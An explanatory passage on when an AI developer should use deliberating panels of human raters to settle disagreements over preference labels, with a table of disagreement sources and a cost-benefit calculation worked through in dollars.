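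People can also dismiss a model more easily than a colleague. One worker thought they could "steam roll the AI", while another found it insistent and said it seemed unwilling to consider their view. If thousands of raters talk to the same model, either fault could make their errors more correlated.

If raters are supposed to have authority, replacing some of them with a model creates a different problem. People who lose a vote may have reason to accept a representative group's decision, but that reason doesn't apply to arguments from the developer's own software.

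### Choosing when to use a panel

The developer should begin by finding out why raters disagree, because many disputes have a cheaper remedy than a panel.

| Source of the disagreement | What to try first | When to use a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or inconsistency | Repeat the comparison later | Rarely |
| Missing context | Add the context | If raters still disagree once they have it |
| Vague instructions | Collect written reasons on sample cases | To write a rule that many labels will use |
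| A fact or argument that some raters have missed | Show raters one another's arguments | If the case is still disputed and a mistake would be costly |
| Different values | Keep the separate votes | If the developer wants the group to decide |

Where there is a right answer, the developer can then compare the benefit with the cost. A panel is worth using if:

(increase in the chance of being right) × (cost of one mistake) × (number of uses) > extra cost of the panel

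In the earlier example, a five-person panel costs $55 more than five separate votes. Suppose it raises the chance of a correct verdict from 84% to 90%. If the developer will use the label only once, the panel is worth using only if a mistake would cost more than $55/0.06, or about $917. Few single training labels matter that much, though one about a dangerous dose of medicine might. If the verdict becomes a rule for 1,000 similar comparisons and improves accuracy by the same amount in each, the panel is worth using if each mistake would cost more than about 92 cents.

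The calculation doesn't apply to disagreements about values, because there is no correct verdict. For a single comparison about Ana and Ben, five separate votes would usually be enough. A panel would be easier to justify if the developer were writing a general rule for how the chatbot should answer when people ask it to divide something scarce, and had agreed in advance to follow the panel's decision.
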